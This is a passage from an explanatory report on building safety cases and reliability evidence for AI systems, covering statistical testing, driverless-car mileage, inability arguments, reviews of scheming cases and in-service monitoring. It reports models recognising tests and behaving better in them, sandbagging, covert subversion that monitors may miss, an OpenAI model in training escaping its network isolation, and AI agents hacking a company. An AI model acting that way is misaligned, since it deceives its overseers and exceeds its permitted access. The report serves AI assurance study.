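| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, errors cluster near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also most common. A plain average over the cells therefore underestimates the error rate, giving 0.30% instead of the weighted estimate of 0.49%.

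The gap between the test error and the weighted estimate is more worrying. A test set drawn at random from the expected use would measure the same quantity directly, yet for the sparse data the test error is almost ten times as high as the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute such gaps to the robustness of these models. The treatment of empty cells may also contribute, because if the AI is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method treats its wrong answer as correct and counts no errors there. Dong and colleagues concede that this step rests on a strong assumption if the AI has regions where it performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label more examples.

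The upper bounds also need checking before anyone relies on them. For the main example, the published bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The formula gives this bound only if the values listed as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.9%.

Images have far too many cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers to estimate how common it is, then test small variations around a random sample of known images. They tried this on a simulated underwater robot that recognises six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and on a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. In both cases the estimates stabilised as the sample grew, although a stable estimate can still be wrong.

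Dong and colleagues also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a model more robust. Adversarial training improved the underwater robot's reliability, but it cut a measure of the wheeled robot's detection accuracy from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

The method would help the container site less than one might expect from the number of trials. The site could test a million small variations of its 200 images of cracked containers, but it would still have only 200 cracked containers. If none of them had a crack at the lid weld, none of the variations would show one. A faint crack also changes an image very little, so the cells would have to be extremely small. Dong and colleagues say that it is hard to justify assuming the estimates for different cells are independent, and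 that training data often differ from the data met in use because developers deliberately balance the classes. They present their solutions as practical compromises. Three years later, the nuclear regulators stated that no method could yet quantify an AI component's failure probability.

### What driverless mileage shows

Driverless cars have produced much more field evidence than the container site could ever collect. In 2016 the American research institute RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The figure comes from the same zero-failure rule, with p set to the human rate of about 10.9 deaths per billion miles, which makes 3/p about 275 million.

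Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has now almost reached that distance. It reports about 271 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas up to June 2026. But RAND's figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the average human rate, there would be only about three deaths over that distance.

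Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide better statistics. According to Waymo, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer crashes. These figures imply about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, even though three is a small number. At the upper 95% limit for a count of three, just under eight crashes, the reduction would still be about 87%.

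The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, separately compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles driven between 2021 and 2024. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the IIHS president concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police.

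That restriction was necessary because companies must report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often report nothing. According to Carrier Management (2026), the researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles met the standard. The result therefore depends on their judgement of which crashes to count. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo because they had no mileage for the other companies.

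The overall difference of 68% also averages over cities with very different results. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. The average reflects Waymo's past mix of driving, so the company cannot assume that the same figure will hold in a new city.

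Waymo's own comparison has further limits. It covers city streets, not motorways. According to Clubic, Waymo also applies a 32% correction to the human figures to account for unreported injury crashes. Without that correction, Waymo's claimed 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three-quarters.

Critics also question what caused the difference. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they point out that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average human-driven fleet that includes old cars, so the result may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters more for judging whether the AI drives better than a person than for judging whether the whole vehicle is safe enough, because the braking system is part of the vehicle.

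Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds in the same article that companies can use aggregate figures in publicity that plays down unusual failures. After a software update, miles driven with the older version are evidence for the safety of the current one only if someone can show that the changes did no harm.

Waymo's mileage supports the claim that its cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where they operated. A claim about deaths is much harder to support, especially if the public expects the cars to be safer than human drivers rather than equally safe. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought that even a tenfold improvement on human drivers would be "nowhere near good enough". They think a target of 100 times better is plausible. Testing that directly would require 27.5 billion miles without a death,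 which would take nearly 140 years at Waymo's recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter.

### Testing or understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from these numbers that testing alone cannot justify the confidence that critical systems need. If we know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, they say, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about one half. One way to derive this is to assume that every failure rate is equally plausible at the start. The chance that n clean trials will be followed by n more is then (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is close to one half for large n. On this basis, testing a system against the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running continuously.

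Aircraft makers avoid this by studying the design. Suppose their engineers are 95% sure that a system contains no faults, and it then runs for 10,000 hours without failing. Bloomfield and Rushby use conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst about the remaining 5%, to argue that the system has a more than 96% chance of running for another 100,000 hours without failing. But the engineers' judgement alone would have justified a figure of 95% before any testing, so the result is reliable only if that judgement is.

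Operators can then extend the claim in stages. They begin with a few aircraft and enough confidence for the first year, then use each year without failures to support a longer claim for a larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. Koopman objects to it when it relies only on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts it when there is good reason for confidence at the start. He also notes that early users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this ethical if the initial risk is already tolerable.

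The container AI seems unlikely to get the same head start. Nobody can be 95% sure it has no faults, because everyone expects it to miss some cracks and nobody can tell which ones by reading its weights. Bloomfield and Rushby think random testing and robustness checks provide very low confidence in such a component, so the assurance has to come from guards and other parts of the architecture.

Some defend relying on statistical and field evidence. Dong and colleagues argue that machine learning calls for explicitly probabilistic claims, and that the large amount of road data makes the problem easier for self-driving cars. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road safety offices, argued in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these technologies by consistent data over millions of miles, not by isolated incidents.

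Field evidence can also reveal hazards that nobody thought of. Engineers check a design against requirements, which may leave out a hazard. A car on a public road can meet situations missing from those requirements. This is a good argument for gathering field evidence, but a weaker one for relying on it before deployment, because that would expose the public to the undiscovered hazards.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistical testing and operating experience can support a plausible case at modest levels of risk, given some analysis to justify the assumptions. They also cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer over time, even if some repairs are imperfect. Their objection is strongest for failures so rare that no feasible test would produce one. Waymo's record on injury crashes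 is already informative, and it would be unreasonable to disregard it just because nobody fully understands the software.

The container AI falls between these cases. A test can establish a limit of 1 in 1,000, but only if the site can make about 3,000 convincing cracks. Changing the design may be cheaper. If the second check missed 1 in 1,000 of the cracked containers that got past the AI, instead of 1 in 100, the AI could miss 1 in 100 and the site would need only 299 cracked containers to test it. The site would then have to justify the better second check, so the change is worthwhile only if engineers can understand that check well enough to justify it by more than counting its failures. They might be able to do this for a pressure test, because they can calculate how fast air escapes through a crack of a given size.

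## Evidence for systems built on general-purpose models

The container AI answers one question, so the site can test it by counting wrong answers. Suppose the site also wants an assistant that reads inspection records, answers staff questions about them and drafts the papers that release a container to the store. The site would probably build it on a large general-purpose model rented from a supplier, like the models behind ChatGPT. The site would learn much less from counting this assistant's wrong answers.

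### What changes with a general-purpose model

The site cannot list everything the assistant will have to do. Staff will ask about records and procedures, but also about things nobody foresaw, such as whether a scratched lid matters. A statistical test needs inputs in the proportions expected in use, and those proportions are unknown for unforeseen questions. There may also be no agreed right answers. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often compare such systems with a human or automated process that nobody formally certified. A claim that the new system is no worse than the existing process is weak if nobody measured how well that process worked.

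A system's behaviour depends on its model, but also on its instructions, the documents it retrieves, its tools and the way people work with it. For example, a mistake that produces an incorrect sentence in an assistant that can only read records can produce a false record in one that can edit them, even if both run on the same model. Testing the model alone therefore does not cover either system. The supplier may also update the model without notice, so staff may be using a version that the site never tested.

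The model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which undermines the zero-failure rule. Let p be the rate of harmful answers in normal use, and r the share of tests that the model recognises. If it always behaves well in those, and would otherwise fail equally often in all tests, each trial goes wrong with probability p(1 − r). A run of n trials without a failure then supports only this limit:

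p < 3 / (n(1 − r))

The failure-rate limit supported by 3,000 clean trials depends on r, the share of tests the model recognises, which is unknown at the site. The limit is 1 in 1,000 if the model recognises no tests, and 1 in 100 if it recognises 9 in 10. If it recognises every test, the trials support no limit.

Developers know more about their models than customers do. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expect developers of the most capable general-purpose models to explain why those models are safe enough. They do not count companies that build products on the models as developers. The container site would therefore still have to write its own safety case for the assistant, using whatever evidence the developer shares.

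### Arguing that the model cannot cause the harm

An inability argument holds that a model lacks the skills to cause a given harm. Developers make this argument, usually without spelling it out, whenever they cite tests of a model's capabilities to show that it is safe. In the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the British government body and the Centre for the Governance of AI spell it out for cyberattacks. The argument runs from a threat to a test result:

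| Step | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The model helps someone without expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure | The analysts overlook an easier attack |
| Proxy task | Capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text | A real attack needs different skills |
| Test | The model tries the exercises alone, or people try them with and without its help | The testers fail to bring out the model's full ability |
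| Result | The model scores below the level that would make it dangerous | The level is wrong, or the score is too close to it |

The institute analyses only the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot manage those is very unlikely to manage harder ones. This is sensible if the same tasks are easy for models and for people. But a model might fail a simple exercise because of an awkward menu and still find a software flaw that most experts would miss.

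The institute gives no scores, but invented ones can illustrate how much such a test can establish. Suppose a model solves none of 30 exercises. By the zero-failure rule, it could still be able to solve almost 10% of exercises of this kind. Repeated attempts at one exercise, like repeated photographs of one container, would not count as new trials. Now suppose the model's successor solves 4 of the 30, and the developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve 20%. The successor's score is below that level but does not rule out that it is dangerous, because a model able to solve 28% of such exercises would still have about a 5% chance of solving 4 or fewer.

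The institute accepts that confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold. Doubts about the threshold, the realism of the exercises and sandbagging (a model deliberately performing below its ability) then matter more. The institute expects cases for more capable models to also rely on safeguards. A cyber inability argument already fails for some models. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

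### An outside review of DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The case covered the model Gemini 2.5 Pro and made two main claims:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is in.
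- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the safety case, each working about one day a week for three months. They first read it separately to avoid groupthink. Then they modelled the system, traced ways it could cause harm, looked for counterexamples and weighed the evidence. They also wrote structured arguments against the case, called counter-cases. Throughout, they tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to offset any bias among the case's authors towards finding it safe.

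For the first claim, DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. DeepMind labelled its evidence as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

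The second example is weaker than the first, because the reviewers' definition of severe harm starts at $1 billion in losses. Both were accidents, so they do not show whether ordinary oversight would stop a deliberate saboteur, but they do show that a single bad change can pass ordinary controls and do great damage before anyone can react. A model with permission to make such changes might therefore not need much stealth to do similar damage.

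DeepMind relied on behavioural tests to support the second claim. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that this would hold in real use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness. DeepMind had also not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging.

DeepMind's case needs only one of the two inabilities, so it can still hold if the model turns out to have one of the abilities. But the chance that the model has both is not simply the product of the chances that it has each, because a model that hid its ability in one set of tests would probably hide it in the other too.

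The reviewers also could not tell exactly what the case covered. DeepMind had not defined severe harm or specified whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It limited the case to internal deployment, which could mean use by a few teams or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield helped to create, so DeepMind's departures from the notation they expected matter less than its undefined terms. They also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and considered its gaps typical of the field. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers describe their work as only a first response, without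 the repeated exchanges that another review might include.

### Arguing that the model can but will not

Once a model can cause the harm, its developer can argue that safeguards would prevent it or that the model would not try to cause it. The second argument is often called a trustworthiness argument, which uses "trustworthiness" more narrowly than this report does. It requires evidence about how the model tends to behave, including when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking.

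Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is due to examine an argument of this kind inside OpenAI. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other assessors on 16 November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action against the developers' intentions:

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What could mislead an assessor |
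|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data and the rules for rewarding answers | One flawed exercise among thousands |
| Strong tests do not bring it out | Results of tests and of deliberate attempts to provoke it | The model recognises the tests |
| The model has not attempted it in internal use | Logs and alerts | The monitors miss an attempt |
| The reasoning behind it would be detectable | Trials of the monitors on known examples | Real subversion looks different from the examples |

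The second and third claims are about behaviour, and they are convincing only if the fourth is true. A year of logs with no recorded attempt is poor evidence if the monitors would have missed one.

Behavioural tests alone cannot establish that a model is well behaved, because a model that behaves well only in tests can get the same results. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% belief that the model is badly behaved, and that a well-behaved model always passes. If a badly behaved model would pass only 1 time in 10, a pass reduces that 20% to about 2%. If it would pass 9 times in 10, a pass reduces it only to about 18%. The assessor therefore needs to know how likely a badly behaved model is to pass, and cannot learn this from more passes by the model being assessed.

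Developers could estimate how well their tests catch misbehaviour by deliberately training a model to misbehave and then testing it. As with cracks made to test an inspection method, deliberate misbehaviour may be easier to spot than the kind that arises by accident. Evidence from a model's internals could also help. Goodfire, another of the four assessors, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training.

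Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### Have frontier safety cases left safety engineering behind?

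Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that developers and AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. Advocates justify safety cases for frontier AI by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power, but this justification fails if the methods from those industries do not carry over.

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise the timing of frontier AI safety cases. In established industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired. Frontier cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test aircraft don't crash. They also criticise the notation in the cyber inability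 template, which links evidence to the claim that the AI poses no risk of a novel cyberattack without an argument in between.

One proposal is to identify hazards first, then reduce each one during development, deployment and use, and record who accepts the remaining risk. Its worked example covers two hazards: a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers would also keep hazard logs, which are running records of each hazard and the action taken on it.

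By contrast, Long (2026), a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that it is unclear how to apply these methods to advanced AI, or whether they work, because each step soon runs into unsolved scientific problems. The first step, for example, is to define the system's boundary. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody is responsible for some risks, and if it is too wide, the designer is responsible for things nobody can control. With an AI that writes and runs its own programs, engineers would have to decide whether those programs are part of the system before knowing what they will be. Long thinks the answers depend on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how agents reason and act.

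The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A developer can keep a hazard log and record training decisions without a theory of agents, so the scientific problems are not a reason to omit them. But the established methods do not solve the problem of testing a model that may recognise tests. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo that cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those rates also come from tests, so their reliability depends on how many of the tests the models recognised.

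### Connecting the model to the whole system

A developer's evidence about a model does not show that the container site's assistant is safe, because a model that cannot help with a cyberattack might still confuse two container numbers. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to address both kinds of concern in one case. BIG stands for balanced (weighing safety against other ethical concerns), integrated (combining social and technical evidence) and grounded (keeping to established safety practice).

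The top of the case is an ethical argument, which includes the claim that benefits and remaining risks are shared fairly. A system argument about hazards, safeguards and the people involved supports it. Below that are arguments about the models, with one form for models trained for a specific purpose and another for general-purpose models. The two can be linked when a tool for a specific purpose builds on a general-purpose model.

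For the site's assistant, the general-purpose argument would use the developer's capability tests and outside audits, and the purpose-specific argument would use the site's own tests of answers drawn from its records. The system argument would cover the limits on what the assistant can edit and the human check before a container is released. The ethical argument would address questions such as whether the workers who handle the containers bear more risk so that the office can save time.

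This arrangement also makes some claims about "dangerous capabilities" more precise. Habli and colleagues point out that a model cannot cause a biological attack on its own, because someone must also have the intent and the resources. The case can therefore include safeguards outside the model. But the structure doesn't strengthen weak evidence. If the site's supplier shares only a summary of its tests, the general-purpose argument will be weak even if it connects well to the rest of the case.

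Lee and colleagues, at the Australian science agency CSIRO, offer more detailed building blocks. They reviewed 112 studies and sorted claims into three types, which the site might use like this:

| Type of claim | Example for the assistant | Evidence the site might seek |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based | Its summaries match the inspection records | Empirical: compare a sample with the records |
| Constraint-based | It is safe as long as it can read records but not change them | Formal methods: prove that the access rules block every change |
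| Capability-based | It cannot help an outsider break into the site's network | Expert-driven: ask security specialists to try |

The list of evidence also includes mechanistic evidence about a model's internal workings, comparisons with other systems, results from models or simulations, and data from operation. Arguments connecting evidence to a claim can demonstrate it directly, compare the system with an alternative, explain a cause, weigh risks or appeal to a norm. Lee and colleagues intend the categories to overlap. Their templates combine these elements for recurring problems, such as judging an AI when there is no agreed right answer. The researchers tried the approach on an AI that evaluates bids for government contracts.

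The categories can reveal a gap, such as a constraint-based claim supported only by an expert's opinion, but they do not measure how strong the evidence is. For the assistant, a proof that it cannot edit records would probably be stronger evidence than a thousand polite answers in a test, but the site's engineers have to make that judgement.

### When the next model makes the evidence obsolete

An inability case does not stay valid for long because developers are working to build the capabilities the model lacks. Barrett and colleagues note that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful. They want such a case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

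Evidence that a model will not cause harm it is capable of causing can also lapse, even if the test results stay the same. Suppose one model recognises half the tests and passes 3,000 in a row. By the earlier formula, its rate of harmful answers in normal use is below 1 in 500. If its successor recognises 99% of the tests, the same result supports only a limit of 1 in 10, which is 50 times weaker.

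In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says it wants structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It describes full safety cases as a goal and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines state that developers should both track whether models recognise tests and set levels that block further progress.

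*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure for challenging a safety case. A second team member looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case has a veto. If someone finds a new problem that may invalidate the case, the company must start its plan for pausing all the affected runs.

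On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past its network isolation and gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). Any claim that the isolation would hold was now false, even if earlier tests had supported it.

Models can also become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. Evidence that monitors could follow one model's reasoning therefore cannot be assumed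 to apply to the next, and logs that show no problems may be weaker evidence of safety for the newer model.

The September guidelines partly address the complaint that safety cases for frontier models begin too late, because they apply during training. They cover only reinforcement learning, but in November OpenAI described safety reviews before a model moves into internal use and again before public release. The container site would receive only the finished model. If tests of a new version found no problems, the site would need the developer to disclose how often that version recognises that it is being tested, and how well monitors can follow its reasoning, to interpret the result.

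## Checking in service that the system stays trustworthy

To support a claim of continued trustworthiness, the container site needs evidence from after the AI enters service, because test results cover only the AI as it was before. The AI's misses in service will provide very little evidence, because even at a miss rate of 1 in 100, ten times the limit, it would miss a crack only about once in ten years. The site therefore has to look for signs that something its safety case relies on has changed.

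### From assumptions to measurements

Operators can use the safety case to decide what to monitor. In the templates for Dstl, Bloomfield and colleagues note that any claim made without justification becomes an assumption. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs, writing in 2022 for KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety and standards, see an advantage in writing such assumptions down, because operators can then monitor them and find weaknesses in the case early.

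For each assumption that could cease to hold, the site chooses a measurement that would reveal the change, sets a threshold, names someone to act, and decides what will happen to the containers in the meantime:

| Assumption | Measurement | Threshold | Who acts | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lighting matches the trial | A photograph of a grey card each morning | Brightness 5% off | Shift supervisor | Hold containers until the lamps are right |
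| The containers look like those in the trial | Difference between this month's images and the trial's | A level set before service | Inspection engineer | Examine unfamiliar containers by hand |
| The AI misses at most 1 crack in 1,000 | Planted containers with known cracks | Two misses in five weeks | Safety manager | Examine every container by hand |
| The second check misses at most 1 in 100 of the cracks that get past the AI | Known cracked containers, sent on as if the AI had passed them | Two misses in 30 | Safety manager | Add another inspector |
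| About 10 cracked containers arrive each year | Number of cracked containers found | 16 in a year | Purchasing manager | Tighten the limit on the AI and inspect the supplier's stock |

The last assumption is not about the AI at all, but the limit of 1 in 1,000 depends on it.

The site should set the thresholds before the system enters service, because people can easily explain away a worrying reading once the line is running. The person responsible for acting on the readings also needs the power to stop the line. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of trustworthy robots, warns that monitoring gives limited protection if it detects a problem too late, or if operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene.

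The fallback needs enough capacity too. About 96 containers arrive each week. If the staff can examine only 20 a week by hand, the queue will grow by 76 a week, and the safety manager will be under pressure to switch the AI back on.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires developers to monitor their safety cases with safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI consists of a measured value, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that comparing the first two supports or undermines. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators*, explain why all three are necessary. A miss rate of 1% for one camera is not an SPI, because whether 1% is good enough depends on what the other sensors contribute. Ride smoothness is not an SPI either if it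 supports no safety claim, even if passengers care about it.

Some SPIs, called lagging indicators, count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators are early signs, such as pedestrians that one sensor failed to detect or a fail-safe that activated unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone, according to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. At the container site, a leak in the store would be a lagging indicator, and it might appear years after the AI passed the container. A missed planted crack or a rise in rejected images would give much earlier warning.

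But a leading indicator is useful only if it predicts the harm. UL 4600 therefore recommends comparing its predictions with the losses that followed, and adjusting the indicator to match. A large fleet of cars may have enough minor collisions for this comparison. The container site will probably never have enough leaks, so engineers there must use their understanding of how the system works to argue that a leak is more likely when a planted crack is missed.

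SPIs are better at showing that a claim is false than that it is true. Koopman and Kane treat a breached threshold as proof that the claim is false, while Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false without any SPI showing it. Even a breach is not proof when the measurement depends partly on chance. Koopman and Kane recognise this for rare events. If a fleet is allowed one incident of some kind per 100 million km, a single incident may be within that limit, and only the whole fleet's record can show whether there are too many.

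Ratiu and colleagues analyse the weak points in this approach. A large safety case has too many claims for each to have its own SPI, and a warning may come too late to prevent a loss. They propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the other indicators. One of these would trigger if a loss occurred while every lower-level indicator looked normal. If the container site found a leaking container in its store after a year without a warning, it would need to check whether it lacked an indicator, as well as whether it had missed a crack.

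The response depends on how much the risk has increased. For vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues list lowering speeds, shrinking the operating area and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. Developers must also find the cause, which may lie in the safety case instead of the vehicle.

### What can drift

Engineers call gradual or sudden change of this kind drift. It can affect five parts of the container system, and the site can detect some of these changes without knowing which containers are really cracked:

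| What drifts | Example | Can the site see it without the right answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The supplier switches to a matt coating | Usually, by comparing images |
| Relation between input and truth | Marks that used to be harmless scuffs now have cracks beneath them | No |
| Equipment | Dirt builds up on the lens | Usually, by photographing a test card |
| Users | The inspector spends 5 seconds on each container instead of 30 | Partly: the site can time the check but not see what it missed |
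| Safeguards | The light meter sticks at "normal" | Only by testing it, for instance by switching off a lamp |

SafeML, a method described in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), checks for drift in the inputs by comparing the distribution of a feature in recent data with its distribution in the reference data. It uses the difference to estimate how much the classifier's performance may have fallen. Suppose 10% of the trial images at the container site were darker than a certain level, and 45% of this month's images are. The gap at that level is 35 percentage points, and one common measure of distance is the largest such gap at any level. When the distance passes a threshold, a person takes over or investigates. Researchers have tried SafeML in several applications, including self-driving systems and drone inspection of wind turbine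 blades.

The distance can be large even if the AI hasn't become worse. If the supplier printed a bigger logo on each container, the images would change but the cracks might be just as visible. It is more dangerous for the distance to stay small when the AI has become worse. Only 1 container in 500 is cracked, so if the cracks became fainter and nothing else changed, 99.8% of the images would look exactly as before. The distance would hardly change, even if the AI had begun to miss half the cracks.

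Comparing images also cannot reveal a change in how images relate to their correct labels, because the images themselves may stay the same. The site therefore has to establish the correct labels for at least some containers, for example by checking a random sample with dye. But a sample of 500 would contain only one cracked container on average, so this would detect only very large changes in the miss rate.

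### Planting known cracks

A quicker way to obtain correct answers is to put containers with known cracks on the line, as the site might already do to test its inspector. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Suppose the container site plants 60 cracked containers a week, or 300 in five weeks. If the AI's miss rate has grown from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the chance that it will miss at least one of them is:

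1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

The zero-failure rule again requires 299 items, so an alarm at the first miss would detect this drift within five weeks with 95% probability. But an AI that still misses 1 in 1,000 has a 26% chance of missing at least one of the 300, which would set off a false alarm. Over the ten or so five-week periods in a year, the site would have two or three false alarms.

Waiting for a second miss reduces the false alarms, but also makes the site more likely to overlook real drift. To recover the lost detection, it must test for longer:

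| Alarm rule | Chance of a false alarm, at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of detecting drift to 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One miss in 5 weeks | 26% | 95% |
| Two misses in 5 weeks | 4% | 80% |
| Two misses in 8 weeks | 8% | 95% |
| Three misses in 11 weeks | 3% | 96% |

The site cannot have quick detection, few false alarms and few planted containers all at once. Which of these it should give up depends on how much harm a delay would do. At a miss rate of 1 in 100, and with the second check working as assumed, 0.001 cracked containers a year would enter the store undetected. The budget is 0.0001 a year, so five weeks of undetected drift would use up about a year's budget. The site may be able to tolerate that and choose the slower rule. Without the second check, the same five weeks would use up about 100 years' budget.

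A two-stage response allows a sensitive first alarm without a long shutdown after each false one, provided the site can find the extra containers and people. After one miss, the site could examine containers by hand for a week while it plants another 300. If the AI missed any of those, the site would keep it switched off and look for a cause.

Small changes take longer to detect. If the miss rate rose only to 1 in 200, five times the limit, the two-miss rule would have a 44% chance of detecting the change within five weeks.

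These calculations also assume that the planted containers represent current stock. If the supplier switches to a matt coating and the site keeps planting glossy containers, the AI can pass every test while missing 4 in 10 of the real cracks. An image comparison can show that the containers have changed, but the site then needs to plant matt ones to find out whether the AI misses more cracks in them.

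Even 60 test containers a week is a lot for a site that receives 96 real ones. The site could feed the AI stored images instead, but that would bypass the camera and lamps, so dirt on the lens would go unnoticed. Reusing the same 60 physical containers would test the equipment well. If the AI misses a crack it has found every week for a year, something has probably changed. But 60 containers shown five times are not 300 independent trials, so the probabilities in the table would no longer apply.

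Planting cracked test containers also creates a hazard, because one could end up in the store. The site needs to mark each one in a way that neither the AI nor the inspector can see, and account for all of them before it releases a batch. An inspector who sees 60 cracked containers a week may also stay more alert than one who sees 10 a year, so the catch rate could fall below the measured rate as soon as the planting stops.

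### A sepsis alarm that drifted

Hospitals have found it hard to monitor an AI in service. Epic, whose software holds patient records at many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model did not have to pass a Food and Drug Administration review, and no formal system monitored its performance across hospitals, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

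In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and rarely found any that staff had not already flagged, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites similar results for admitted patients, with only 12% of alerts correct.

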